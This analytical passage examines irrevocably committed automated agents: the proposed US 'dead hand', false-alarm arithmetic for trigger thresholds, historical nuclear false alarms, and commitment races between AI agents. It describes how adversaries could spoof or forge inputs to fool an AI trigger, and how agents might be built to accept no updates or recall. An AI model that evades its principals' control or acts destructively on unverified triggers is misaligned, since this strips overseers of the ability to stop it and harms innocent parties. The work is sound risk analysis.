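About five years later, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they described how this might work. Soon after an election, the president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and pick a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice made in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary they had done so. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment, and any disagreement would go to a human.

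The proposal for an American dead hand is mainly about a president who can't respond, while Schwartz and Horowitz studied a threat that a leader might not want to carry out. Few adversaries doubt that a living president would retaliate for a nuclear attack on American cities, so their survey results are weak evidence for the proposal. The commitment also isn't irrevocable, because the president could switch back to manual control at any time before the system detected an attack.

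A reply in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had published the proposal, called an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster" and accused Lowther and McGiffin of misreading current trends, assessing nuclear threats unrealistically and expecting too much of automation. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin had themselves pointed out a difference, but it is hardly reassuring. Perimeter left the launch to an officer in a bunker, whereas their system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

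In the follow-up, they insist that the AI would have no decision-making authority because the president would already have decided. But the president would have decided only the list of responses. In automatic mode, software would still decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled, and a mistake about either could start a nuclear war.

They acknowledge some of the technical problems. They note that a program can learn the game of Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. Schwartz and Horowitz add that hackers might trigger a launch or disable the system just before an attack. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, want a human to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

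The best argument against the dead hand is that there is another way to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend forces that can survive a first strike, which would leave a government with less reason to automate. Lowther and McGiffin considered such forces, including land-based missiles moved by road and rail, but objected that this would mean absorbing the first strike, with many American deaths, and radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. Those are real drawbacks, but surviving forces give whoever is left in charge time to check whether the attack happened, which an automatic response does not.

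Automation can also add very little compliance, because no country has ever attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, so *s*₀ is already close to 100%. If a mistaken launch would do as much harm as the attack it was meant to prevent, the system would have to misfire less often than it prevented attacks to be worthwhile. Those attacks may come less than once a century, so nobody could test a system well enough to be confident of that.

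### What to assume about compliance

If the nine-point effect among MPs applied directly to the running example, which is a generous assumption, compliance would rise from 60% to 69%, leaving 31 transgressions a century instead of 40. The committed agent would lose about 33 a year, compared with 4 for the flexible agent. Starting from 60%, a nine-point gain is enough only if a transgression harms the threatener more than three times as much as an execution and the trigger never misfires. The public's answers are even less encouraging. Automation reduced support for crossing the line by about one ninth, while the example requires commitment to prevent more than nine in ten transgressions.

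However, these percentages measure how many people hold an opinion, while *s* measures how many periods the target complies in, so they shouldn't be read as values of *s*. If a government follows the majority, a drop in support from 54% to 45% reverses its decision, but a drop from 47% to 42% doesn't change it. A small effect on opinion could therefore change behaviour a lot when the target is close to undecided, and not at all when it isn't.

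The surveys may also understate the effect of an irrevocable commitment, because no respondent was told that the launch was impossible to stop. A target might respond more strongly if it could verify that the launch was unstoppable, but it would respond less if it doubted the whole story.

Automation can also add credibility without binding anyone. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that autonomous weapons greatly lower the cost of using force, which helps a strong state make believable threats against a weak one. With a lower *K*, the threatener's cost of execution, even a flexible agent might plausibly carry out its threat. Little should change between roughly equal states, according to the article, because credible signals there still require putting people at risk. A principal whose agent already has a low *K* should check how much the target believes the threat before giving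 up the power to stop the agent.

A designer who knows nothing specific about the target should assume that automation raises compliance by zero to ten percentage points over an equally explicit threat from a flexible agent. That range is a judgement rather than a statistical estimate. These experiments don't support a case for commitment that depends on compliance rising from 60% to 98%. Such a case would require evidence from the particular target the agent is meant to deter.

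## Setting the trigger so that false alarms are rare enough

In the running example, a threat that keeps its target compliant in 98% of years benefits its owner only if the agent punishes a compliant target in fewer than about 1.9% of years. Whether an agent can stay under that limit depends on its trigger.

### From a score to a trigger

A learned detector is a program that developers train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes in evidence, such as radar returns or network logs, and produces a score that is higher the more the evidence resembles the forbidden act. The designer picks a threshold, and the trigger fires whenever the score exceeds it.

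A low threshold catches more real transgressions, which raises *d*, but it also produces more false triggers, which raises *f*. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the same trade-off in American warning satellites. The satellites detect the heat of missile engines, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A system sensitive enough to detect every launch will also pick up many of these other sources.

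Decision-makers normally set a threshold by comparing the benefit of acting on a true alarm with the harm of acting on a false one. A doctor, for example, treats a patient once the disease is likely enough to justify the side effects. This method doesn't work for a deterrent threat, because carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off by *K* whether or not the alarm is true, and cannot undo a transgression. Leaving aside the effect on future disputes, a threatener who decided only after the alarm would therefore refuse to act at any score, even if the transgression were certain.

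The benefit comes only from the target's expectation of punishment. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold beforehand, based on how it will affect the target's decision. The designer must also stop anyone from raising it later, because a principal who can raise it after an alarm can call off the threat.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a sensor checks once an hour for a forbidden attack. It gives a false alarm in 1 check out of 10,000 and catches 99% of real attacks, which occur in 2% of years. These numbers sound good, but a year contains 8,760 hours. The sensor will average 0.876 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one is

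1 − 0.9999^8760 ≈ 58%

Real attacks produce 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198 alarms a year, so about 2% of alarms are real (0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.876)). A committed agent connected to this sensor would probably punish an innocent target within a year.

The result follows mostly from the base rate, meaning how common real attacks are. The base rate rises in a crisis, but even if the chance of an attack went up tenfold, to 20% a year, more than four in five of this sensor's alarms would still be false.

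Raising the threshold helps a lot, at least in theory. Suppose scores in quiet hours follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores during an attack follow the same curve centred on 6.05. A threshold of 3.72 then gives the sensor just described. The last column shows the deterrence margin if the target loses 100 from an execution.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Alarms that are real | Deterrence margin |
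|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 | 99% | 58% | 2% | 41 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 24% | 7% | 74 |
| 4.5 | 94% | 2.9% | 39% | 91 |
| 5.0 | 85% | 0.25% | 87% | 85 |
| 5.5 | 71% | 0.02% | 99% | 71 |

A designer who simply maximises deterrence will set the threshold at about 4.5, where the margin is widest, but an agent with that setting would misfire in 2.9% of years, which is over the limit. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces the margin by six points and cuts false alarms to about one in 400 years. The threatener is much better off with the higher setting unless the target is often tempted by gains between 85 and 91.

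These figures depend on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail. A threshold of 5 allows one false alarm in about 3.5 million quiet hours, or 400 years, and no developer has recordings that long to check it against. If some rare event that the curve leaves out produces a very high score once every 20 years, *f* is at least about 5% a year at every threshold in this table.

The other remedy is to require two sensors to raise the alarm in the same hour. If each has the original 1-in-10,000 error rate and their errors are independent, both will misfire in one hour out of 100 million. The pair still catches about 98% of attacks, and more than 99% of its joint alarms are real.

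Sensors are rarely that independent. Bad weather, a shared cable or a software bug can affect both at once, and even a small overlap in their errors matters.

| Share of false alarms that hit both sensors | Chance of a joint false alarm in a year | Joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | more than 99% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 69% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 18% |
| 100% | 58% | 2% |

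With a 1% overlap, the threat passes the threatener's 1.9% test, even though nearly a third of executions hit a side that did nothing. It passes because the test includes only the threatener's losses, and it would fail if the test also included the target's.

An overlap of just over 2% is enough for the pair of sensors to fail even the threatener's test, and testing the sensors separately will not reveal the overlap. A few years of logs give a rough idea of how often each sensor misfires on its own, but they are unlikely to include a joint misfire, which happens only about once a century with a 1% overlap.

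### How people recognised four false alarms

Nuclear early warning has the longest record of this problem. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between American command posts about sensor readings and equipment changes. The command posts held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference with senior officers, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. An agent that retaliated against every possible threat would have started a war within days.

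Some of these detections reached senior officers because their cause was unusual. In October 1979, a radar reported a launch and an impact after picking up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that erroneous launch reports could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

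In the best-known example, on 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, with a stated certainty of 99.9%. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar had detected the rising Moon, which its designers had not considered. The 99.9% presumably meant that the echoes matched an attack better than anything else the designers had allowed for.

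Accounts of the reaction range from calm to near panic. According to Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, an Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction and asked for time to check. He switched off the transmitter in the sector that was raising the alarms, and the echoes stopped. Echoes from missiles would have stopped too, so the clue may have been how long they took to stop. Echoes from the Moon would have continued for about two and a half seconds, the time a radar pulse takes to get there and back.

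Stone and Banner date the incident to 6 September. If the more common October date is right, Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting at the time, which was also evidence, independent of the radar, that the alarm was false. Engineers later solved the problem by changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds, so that echoes from the Moon came back on the wrong frequency.

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

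Warning staff contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Studying the display more closely would not have helped much, because programmers had designed the simulation to look like an attack. Some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

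The following summer, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false alarms. It was part of the equipment that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages for other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles, and then 200. Crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A display at the Pentagon later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already. These details come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter.

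Officers had reason to doubt the alarm because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the command posts' displays disagreed with one another, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. NORAD then installed software to detect the error if it happened again. It did on 6 June, but the software failed to detect it, and the crews started their engines again.

These alarms show how two good sensors can share a fault. American designers used satellites that detect heat and radars that detect solid objects so that each could check the other. But both fed into NORAD's analysis, and the chip corrupted the messages after that point. That one chip could therefore have overridden both kinds of sensor for an agent connected to the NORAD line. Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with readings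 taken directly from the sensors.

The most famous false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when Soviet warning satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also did not fully trust the system, which was new. Ground radars, which should have picked up any real missiles minutes later, showed nothing. A satellite had registered sunlight on the tops of clouds as a launch, RFE/RL reports, and the program that was supposed to filter out such reflections had failed.

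In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. The Soviet procedure that Podvig (2025) reconstructs in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* makes that less likely. A confirmed alarm could have led Soviet leaders to issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then have waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after an explosion, the leaders could have decided not to respond. Podvig warns that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, so his account relies heavily on memoirs and interviews.

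A designer can borrow the Soviet approach by making the trigger depend on the harm itself instead of a warning. An agent that guards money could act only once the money is gone, not when network traffic looks like the start of a theft. Odd traffic alone would then not set the agent off, because it cannot empty an account, just as glare on a satellite cannot cause an explosion in Moscow.

Waiting works only if the agent can still punish afterwards. It also doesn't prove who caused the harm. If a bank account is emptied, for example, the bank's own clerk may have done it.

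In all four cases, people compared the alarm with evidence that had not come through the faulty part. They knew how a real attack should look, and they could ring a radar station or switch off a transmitter. A committed agent can make such a check only if its designer connected it to the right evidence in advance, which requires the designer to guess what kind of fault will occur.

The record may also make human judgement look more reliable than it is, because these alarms came when officers had reasons for doubt. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse had they coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Despite repairs, false events had not stopped by the mid-1980s, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

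Brown told Carter in a memo that there was no chance the United States would take an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information, Time reported when the memo came out. He based that assurance on the people who read the data, but an irrevocably committed agent acts without anyone reading the data first.

### Why learned detectors are harder to trust

None of the systems in these incidents used machine learning. A learned detector can have all the same faults, and several more.

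A detector has few or no real attacks to learn from. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a nuclear warning system on simulated data, which makes flaws more likely. For example, the data behind the 1979 false alarm was a simulated attack, so a detector trained on simulated attacks would probably have given it a very high score.

For the same reason, a detector's confidence can be badly misleading. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the cases it scores at 90% are real attacks. Developers often train on equal numbers of attacks and quiet hours, because a realistic mix would contain almost no attacks. Suppose such a detector is perfectly calibrated on its training data and scores a reading at 99%. This means the evidence is 99 times as likely during an attack as in a quiet hour. If a one-hour attack occurs about once in 50 years, there are about 438,000 quiet hours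 for each attack, so the true chance that this reading comes from an attack is about 1 in 4,400.

A designer who knows the base rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic, but correcting for conditions missing from the training data is much harder. The radar at Thule was working properly, but its computer had not been programmed to account for the Moon. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that military records from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to today's conflicts.

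Even short periods of unfamiliar conditions can greatly raise the yearly chance of a false trigger. For the pair of sensors with a 1% overlap, that chance is normally 0.9%. If joint false alarms become ten times as common for a tenth of the year, it rises to about 1.7%, just inside the limit. If joint false alarms become a hundred times as common for the same period, it rises to about 9%.

Developers would normally retrain a detector when conditions change, but they cannot if the agent accepts no updates. If it does accept them, whoever supplies the updates can also disable the threat, so the commitment is no longer irrevocable.

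Lowther and McGiffin's "dead hand" would require several algorithms of different designs to agree on an attack. This is a weaker safeguard against false alarms if the algorithms make the same mistakes, which may happen if developers train them all on the same simulations. For example, three algorithms trained without examples of a moonrise may all classify it as an attack. The designer should therefore measure how often the algorithms are wrong on the same inputs, as well as how often each is wrong.

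Some errors remain even if the detector gets every physical fact right. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles during a submarine training exercise near the Kuril Islands. The projected path of one appeared to reach the United States, and the exercise led to one of the American threat assessment conferences. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether they are a threat.

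An agent that guards a computer network faces this problem all the time. A program that probes the network for weaknesses may belong to a rival preparing an attack or to a security researcher. If the agent threatens to punish "attacks", its detector has to classify such cases, and the people who labelled its training examples may have disagreed about what counts as an attack. A narrower rule, such as one against deleting files, reduces the ambiguity but leaves more harmful acts unpunished.

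There is little direct evidence on how often any of this would cause a false trigger. Horowitz writes that militaries are too early in bringing AI into nuclear systems for an empirical assessment. A designer should not assume that a detector meets a limit as strict as 1.9% a year until someone has measured its errors under realistic conditions.

### Faked triggers

The errors discussed so far have been accidents, but an irrevocable threat also gives other people a reason to cause errors. Suppose company A's agent will wipe company B's servers if B attacks it. A third company that competes with B can fake an attack by B so that A's agent wipes B's servers. The more binding the threat, the more certain the forger can be that A will not stop to investigate.

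Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties could hack or spoof an AI warning system. According to AI Frontiers, making AI systems robust against manipulated inputs has historically been very difficult, and China has recently used wargames to prepare for battles in which each side's AI tries to deceive the other's. The article treats this as one reason governments will not let AI make nuclear decisions. Companies may be less cautious with agents that control money or servers.

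We can learn almost nothing about this risk from tests with ordinary data, because a forger doesn't choose inputs at random. He looks for the one input in a million that fools the detector and uses it when it suits him. A second sensor helps less against forgery than against accidents, since he will try to fake both readings at once. If someone attempts a forgery once every 20 years and succeeds half the time, forgeries alone add 2.5 percentage points to *f*, which is more than the whole limit.

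Like other false triggers, forgeries also weaken deterrence. Company B may also try to disguise a real attack as normal traffic, which lowers *d*.

A designer can guard against forgery by making the trigger depend on evidence that is hard or expensive to fake. A digitally signed order from B is better evidence than an internet address that appears to belong to B, although someone could steal B's signing key. A large financial loss is expensive to stage, unless the forger receives the money.

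### Using AI to remove false alarms

AI could also make false triggers less common. According to Agahi, in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual behaviour in a sensor. Horowitz adds that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think, and that tired, angry or badly trained people make mistakes too.

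These tools would have helped more with some of the historical alarms than with others. A program trained on many images of sunlit clouds might well have recognised the reflections of 1983, although the Soviet system already had a filter for them and it failed. Detecting the chip failure of 1980 would not have required AI, since a simple comparison of NORAD's messages with the sensor readings would have exposed it. The simulation of 1979 would have been much harder to recognise from its content, so a program would have had to trace where the data came from.

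A program that had to classify the radar echoes from the 1960 moonrise as either missiles or aircraft might have chosen missiles, while one with a "none of these" category might have raised no alarm. A designer who wants few false triggers should include that category and have the agent hold its fire when the detector selects it. The drawback is that an attacker using a new method might escape punishment.

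Using a learned model to block executions is safer than using one to start them. Suppose a model checks every joint alarm from the two sensors with a 1% overlap, and blocks 90% of the false alarms and 1% of the real ones. The chance of a false trigger falls from 0.9% a year to about 0.09%, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 69% to about 96%. The agent punishes about 97% of real attacks, down from 98%. Missed transgressions harm the threatener far less than false triggers do, so even a model that blocked one real alarm in ten would be worth having, as long as the target was still deterred.

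However, the model has to block false alarms that the sensors share, and developers have the fewest examples of those. If the model was trained on the same data as the sensors' own software, it may make the same mistakes and block very few of them.

It also gives the target something new to exploit. If the target learns what the model treats as harmless, it can make a real attack look like that. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, but it also prevents the inspection of the whole mechanism that would have convinced the target the threat was real.

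## Checking for incompatible commitments by other agents

An agent with a perfect trigger can still carry out a punishment that nobody wants if the other side has already bound itself to do what the threat forbids. In the running example, suppose the trigger never fires falsely and a target that is free to comply does so in 98% of years. The committed agent then loses 2.1 a year, compared with 4 for a flexible agent. If the target is irrevocably bound to the forbidden act, it transgresses every year, so the committed agent loses 105 a year and the flexible agent 10. Committing to the threat is therefore better than staying flexible only if the chance that the target is already bound is below about 2%.

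The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example of how two agents could make incompatible commitments. Two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each gains by going first, because a rival that sees the lock must choose between accepting 40% and fighting. But verifying a lock takes time, and if the second AI locks in its own 60% before it can verify the first one's move, the successors together demand 120% and neither can lower its demand.

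### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this pressure is general. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat. When two such agents meet, each wants to have committed first.

In his account, being first depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent has to adapt to a rival's commitment once it learns of it, but cannot be deterred by it before then. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it has looked for rival commitments or thought for long, which is also when it is most likely to choose badly.

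In his main example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish bullies heavily, and years later they meet and fight an all-out war because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for a fair split, and they can give different results. Suppose A can gain up to $100 from a deal, and B gains $100 minus 30 cents for every dollar that A gets. The Nash formula, which maximises the product of the gains, gives A $100 and B $70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky formula gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is about $77 each. If A follows the first formula and B the second, A will consider its demand for $100 fair, but B will treat it as bullying.

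Critics reply that a race can trap only agents that give in to whoever commits first. Suppose a rival demands $6 out of $10 and you think $5 is fair. You can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the rival averages just under $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. This rule also works well when the disagreement is honest. If a rival sincerely thinks its fair share is $5.10, you refuse only about 2% of the time, whereas the two AIs in the war punish any excess in full.

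However, the rule deters only rivals that know about it before they make their demand. Against a program already committed to demanding $6, it causes a fight one time in six and gains nothing. A rival could also apply the same trick one level up, by punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Clever agents might not all settle on the same level.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a blunter defence in 1984, which is to ignore all threats. It works only as long as the other side never makes a threat by mistake. In his example, two people share an island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow it up. The victim visibly turns himself into someone who ignores all threats, which ends his slavery because threatening him is now pointless. Then the owner of the bomb forgets this and repeats his old threat. The victim ignores it because he cannot do otherwise,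 and the bomb kills them both.

Another objection is that a rival can refuse to look, like a driver in a game of chicken who puts on a blindfold. But this is itself a way of committing first. The drivers will crash if his opponent throws out her steering wheel because she wrongly thinks he is watching.

Brutal threats and costly fights are also fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI could do it by changing its code. Software may also find it easier to prove that it is bound, and it may be harder to retaliate against or less concerned about its reputation. He calls his claims "weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is big.

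The replies show that a race is not inevitable between agents that understand the problem and know each other's policies. They give much less reason to think a race can be avoided when neither agent can yet see what the other has done, as in the 60% example.

### Why more reliable commitments cause more conflict

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Vincent Crawford's 1982 model was the first to formalise Schelling's idea that bargainers compete to commit themselves. Both sides announce demands. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and decides whether to stand firm. If both would lose a lot, the talks fail.

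*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) summarises an earlier result. When commitments are sufficiently unlikely to hold, both sides make aggressive, incompatible demands in the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own). Each side risks little by asking for too much if it expects its rival to back down.

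Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) simplified the model by replacing the private cost with a fixed probability *q* that an attempt to commit succeeds. Each side can attempt to commit, at a small cost, or stay flexible. For simplicity, suppose that the surplus is 1 and that the two sides split it equally if neither is committed. If only one side is committed, it takes everything, and if both are, they get nothing.

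If both sides attempt, each expects, before the cost of the attempt,

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² / 2 = (1 − *q*²) / 2

The first term is the chance of being the only side committed, and the second is the chance that both attempts fail, multiplied by half the surplus. If *q* is 0.9, both attempts succeed 81% of the time, which leads to conflict. Each side expects 0.09 + 0.005, or 0.095, whereas agreeing would have given it 0.5.

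Whatever its rival does, a side does better by attempting to commit than by staying flexible, as long as the attempt costs less than 0.045. If the rival attempts, attempting is worth 0.095 and staying flexible is worth 0.05, because the flexible side gets half the surplus only when the rival's attempt fails. If the rival stays flexible, attempting is worth 0.95 and staying flexible is worth 0.5.

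| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*q*) | Chance of conflict if both attempt | Each side's expected share | Share from staying flexible while the rival attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

In this model, failed commitments prevent conflict because a side whose attempt to commit fails can still accept the other side's terms. As commitments become more reliable, this happens less often. A designer who makes an agent harder to recall improves its position against a flexible rival, but if the rival's designer does the same, both lose nearly everything.

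If commitment never fails, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes. In two of them, one side takes everything and the other gives in. In the third, conflict is very likely. Under the assumptions above, with an attempt costing 0.01, each side in the third outcome attempts to commit 98% of the time, so they clash in 96% of cases. It is sensible to give in to a rival that is certain to be committed, but the two sides have to know which of them is supposed to give in.

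The demands in this model are also extreme. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why neither side makes a moderate demand. An agent that would get half anyway has no reason to bear the cost of committing to half or less. Once both sides know this, each expects any commitment by the other to be for more than half, so a demand above half succeeds only against a flexible rival. Against such a rival, committing to 80% yields 0.8, while committing to everything 80% of the time and otherwise staying flexible yields an average of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. By this logic, the 60% demands in the Center's example are rather modest.

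### When moderate demands return

These results depend on the two sides meeting only once. Pei lets them bargain again every period, and the last division they reached becomes the status quo, which applies when neither commits. An agent that gives in therefore loses more than today's surplus, because it sets a precedent for every later round. To avoid this, agents commit to half. A rival that demands everything will then usually face such a commitment and get nothing for the period.

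Neither agent can fully rely on the other to demand half. If both always committed to half, one of them would stay flexible to save the small cost of committing, and the other could then take everything. In Pei's equilibrium, the agents therefore choose at random between demanding half, demanding everything and staying flexible. As they become more patient and the cost of committing falls, the probability that each demands half approaches 100%.

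Pei shows that such equilibria exist but does not show that agents will reach them, and inefficient equilibria also exist. A clash in the model also destroys only one period's surplus. Trading agents that lose a day's profit can bargain again the next day, but agents that have wiped each other's servers may not be able to. If the status quo in the model does not depend on what the agents do, they again demand everything.

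*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) also finds that bargainers moderate their demands, but for a different reason. If two demands are incompatible, each side can stick to its own or accept the other's offer, and the further it has to back down, the more it loses by accepting. A milder demand therefore makes the other side more willing to concede.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points and each demands 60. A side that concedes gets what the other side's demand leaves, but loses one point for each point of overlap between the demands. Each side expects to end up with 27 points if the dispute goes on. The demands overlap by 20 points, so conceding would leave a side with 40 − 20 = 20 points, and both would rather hold out. If one side had demanded 55 points, the overlap would be 15. The side demanding 60 would then get 45 − 15 = 30 points by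 conceding, which is better than holding out. The side demanding 55 would get only 40 − 15 = 25 points by conceding, so it would hold out and get its 55 points.

In equilibrium neither side backs down, because a side that expected to concede would have demanded less at the start. Either the demands are exactly compatible, or both sides hold out and reach agreement later. Dutta rules out such delays for bargainers who know each other well enough to renegotiate whenever both would gain.

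This remedy requires that a side can back down by accepting a loss. Dutta notes that if the loss is large enough, conceding is effectively ruled out, and incompatible demands end the round. Even then, his bargainers can make new demands in the next round. An irrevocably committed agent can neither back down nor make a new demand, so a rival gains from slightly reducing its own demand only if that makes the two demands compatible.

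With more than two parties, the risk of delay depends partly on whether the others can go ahead without the most stubborn one. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, each party first tries to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability. A randomly chosen party, whose own commitment lapses, then proposes a division. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium with aggressive demands and delay. If it needs the consent of all but one, or of any smaller majority, agreement is immediate in every equilibrium. The others leave out a party that demands too much, so the parties underbid one another until nobody commits to more than they could expect anyway.

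When agreement must be unanimous, adding parties makes it much less likely. In the most aggressive equilibrium, a round succeeds only if at most one of the parties responding to the proposal is still committed. If commitments hold 90% of the time, the chance of success in each round is 19% with three parties, 2.8% with four and less than 0.4% with five.

Three parties can also agree immediately under unanimity, but only if commitments hold at least half the time. A responder who raises a moderate demand gains if the other responder's commitment fails and loses if it holds, so reliable commitments discourage responders from demanding more. However, the aggressive equilibrium is still possible at the same reliability, and a designer cannot choose which equilibrium the agents reach.

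Four companies whose agents share a data centre could agree that any three may decide how to divide it. Each agent would then have much less reason to lock in an extreme demand. The rule would not help against an agent that threatens to destroy the data centre, because the others could not avoid the damage by excluding it. It also would not help when there are only two parties, since any agreement between them needs both to consent.

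### What people do when they can commit

People avoid these clashes better than the simple theory suggests, at least with practice. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena divide €12 in pairs. One student proposed a division, and if the responder refused it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions nobody could commit beforehand. In others the responder could commit to a minimum share, and in others both students could do so at the same time. These commitments always succeeded, and nobody could take them back. Each student played 16 rounds, with a new partner every time.

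A selfish responder who can commit should demand €10, because the proposer would still get €2 by accepting. In the experiment nobody did this, and most demands were close to half the money. When both students could commit, nearly all their demands ended up at €5 or €6. In the last rounds almost every pair agreed, and agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the sessions without commitments.

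The students had advantages that many AI agents will lack, so this result is less encouraging for irrevocable commitments than it looks. An equal split of a sum of money is an obvious point of agreement, while the AIs in Kokotajlo's example disagreed about what split was fair. The students also had to learn to agree. Agreement became roughly two percentage points more likely with each round, and each failure cost a pair €10. Agents that make destructive threats cannot learn this way, because each failure would mean carrying out a threat.

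Some of the experimental evidence is less encouraging. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a related study by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders could choose how costly it would be to back down. Telling responders what the proposer had already committed to did not change how they committed. If designers behave the same way, telling them about a rival's commitments will not be enough, and someone will have to make them act on that information.

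### What to find out before committing

A designer should begin by listing everyone who could have made a binding commitment on the same matter. The list should include the target, the target's allies, who may have promised to defend it, and other agents working for the same principal. For example, two departments of one company could each instruct an agent to make a final offer to the same supplier without telling each other.

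Next, the designer should look for at least one outcome in which every agent keeps its commitments. Demands for shares of the same resource are compatible if they total no more than 100%, so a demand for 60% is compatible with one for 40% but not with another for 60%. For threats, the designer should check whether the target could obey without breaking a commitment of its own. The exact wording matters, because two agents that have both promised to punish "aggression" may mean different things by it.

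If no such outcome exists, the agent's options depend on whether the rival can still back down and how much it would lose by doing so. A rival that would lose only a finite amount may back down if the demand on it is small enough. If the rival is irrevocably committed, the agent can avoid conflict only by not making the incompatible commitment.

A rival may show the commitments that help it and hide the rest. Even if it can prove that it has signed a contract, it can hardly prove that no other program has its credentials and different instructions. The designer should therefore treat a search that finds no incompatible commitments as evidence, but not proof, that none exist, and compare the remaining uncertainty with a limit like the 2% above.

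How long verification takes matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose two agents each pick a random moment in the same 24 hours to commit. Each checks first and gives way if it finds an earlier commitment, but verification takes an hour, so a check reveals only commitments more than an hour old. The agents clash if they choose moments less than an hour apart, which has a probability of about 8%. The probability falls to 1.4% if verification takes ten minutes and rises to 44% if it takes six hours.

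Agents seldom commit at random times. If two agents commit within an hour of the same news, a check that takes an hour to detect a commitment won't reveal the first before the second is made. AI agents could make this problem worse, because a program can commit itself in seconds, while an audit of its code may take days.

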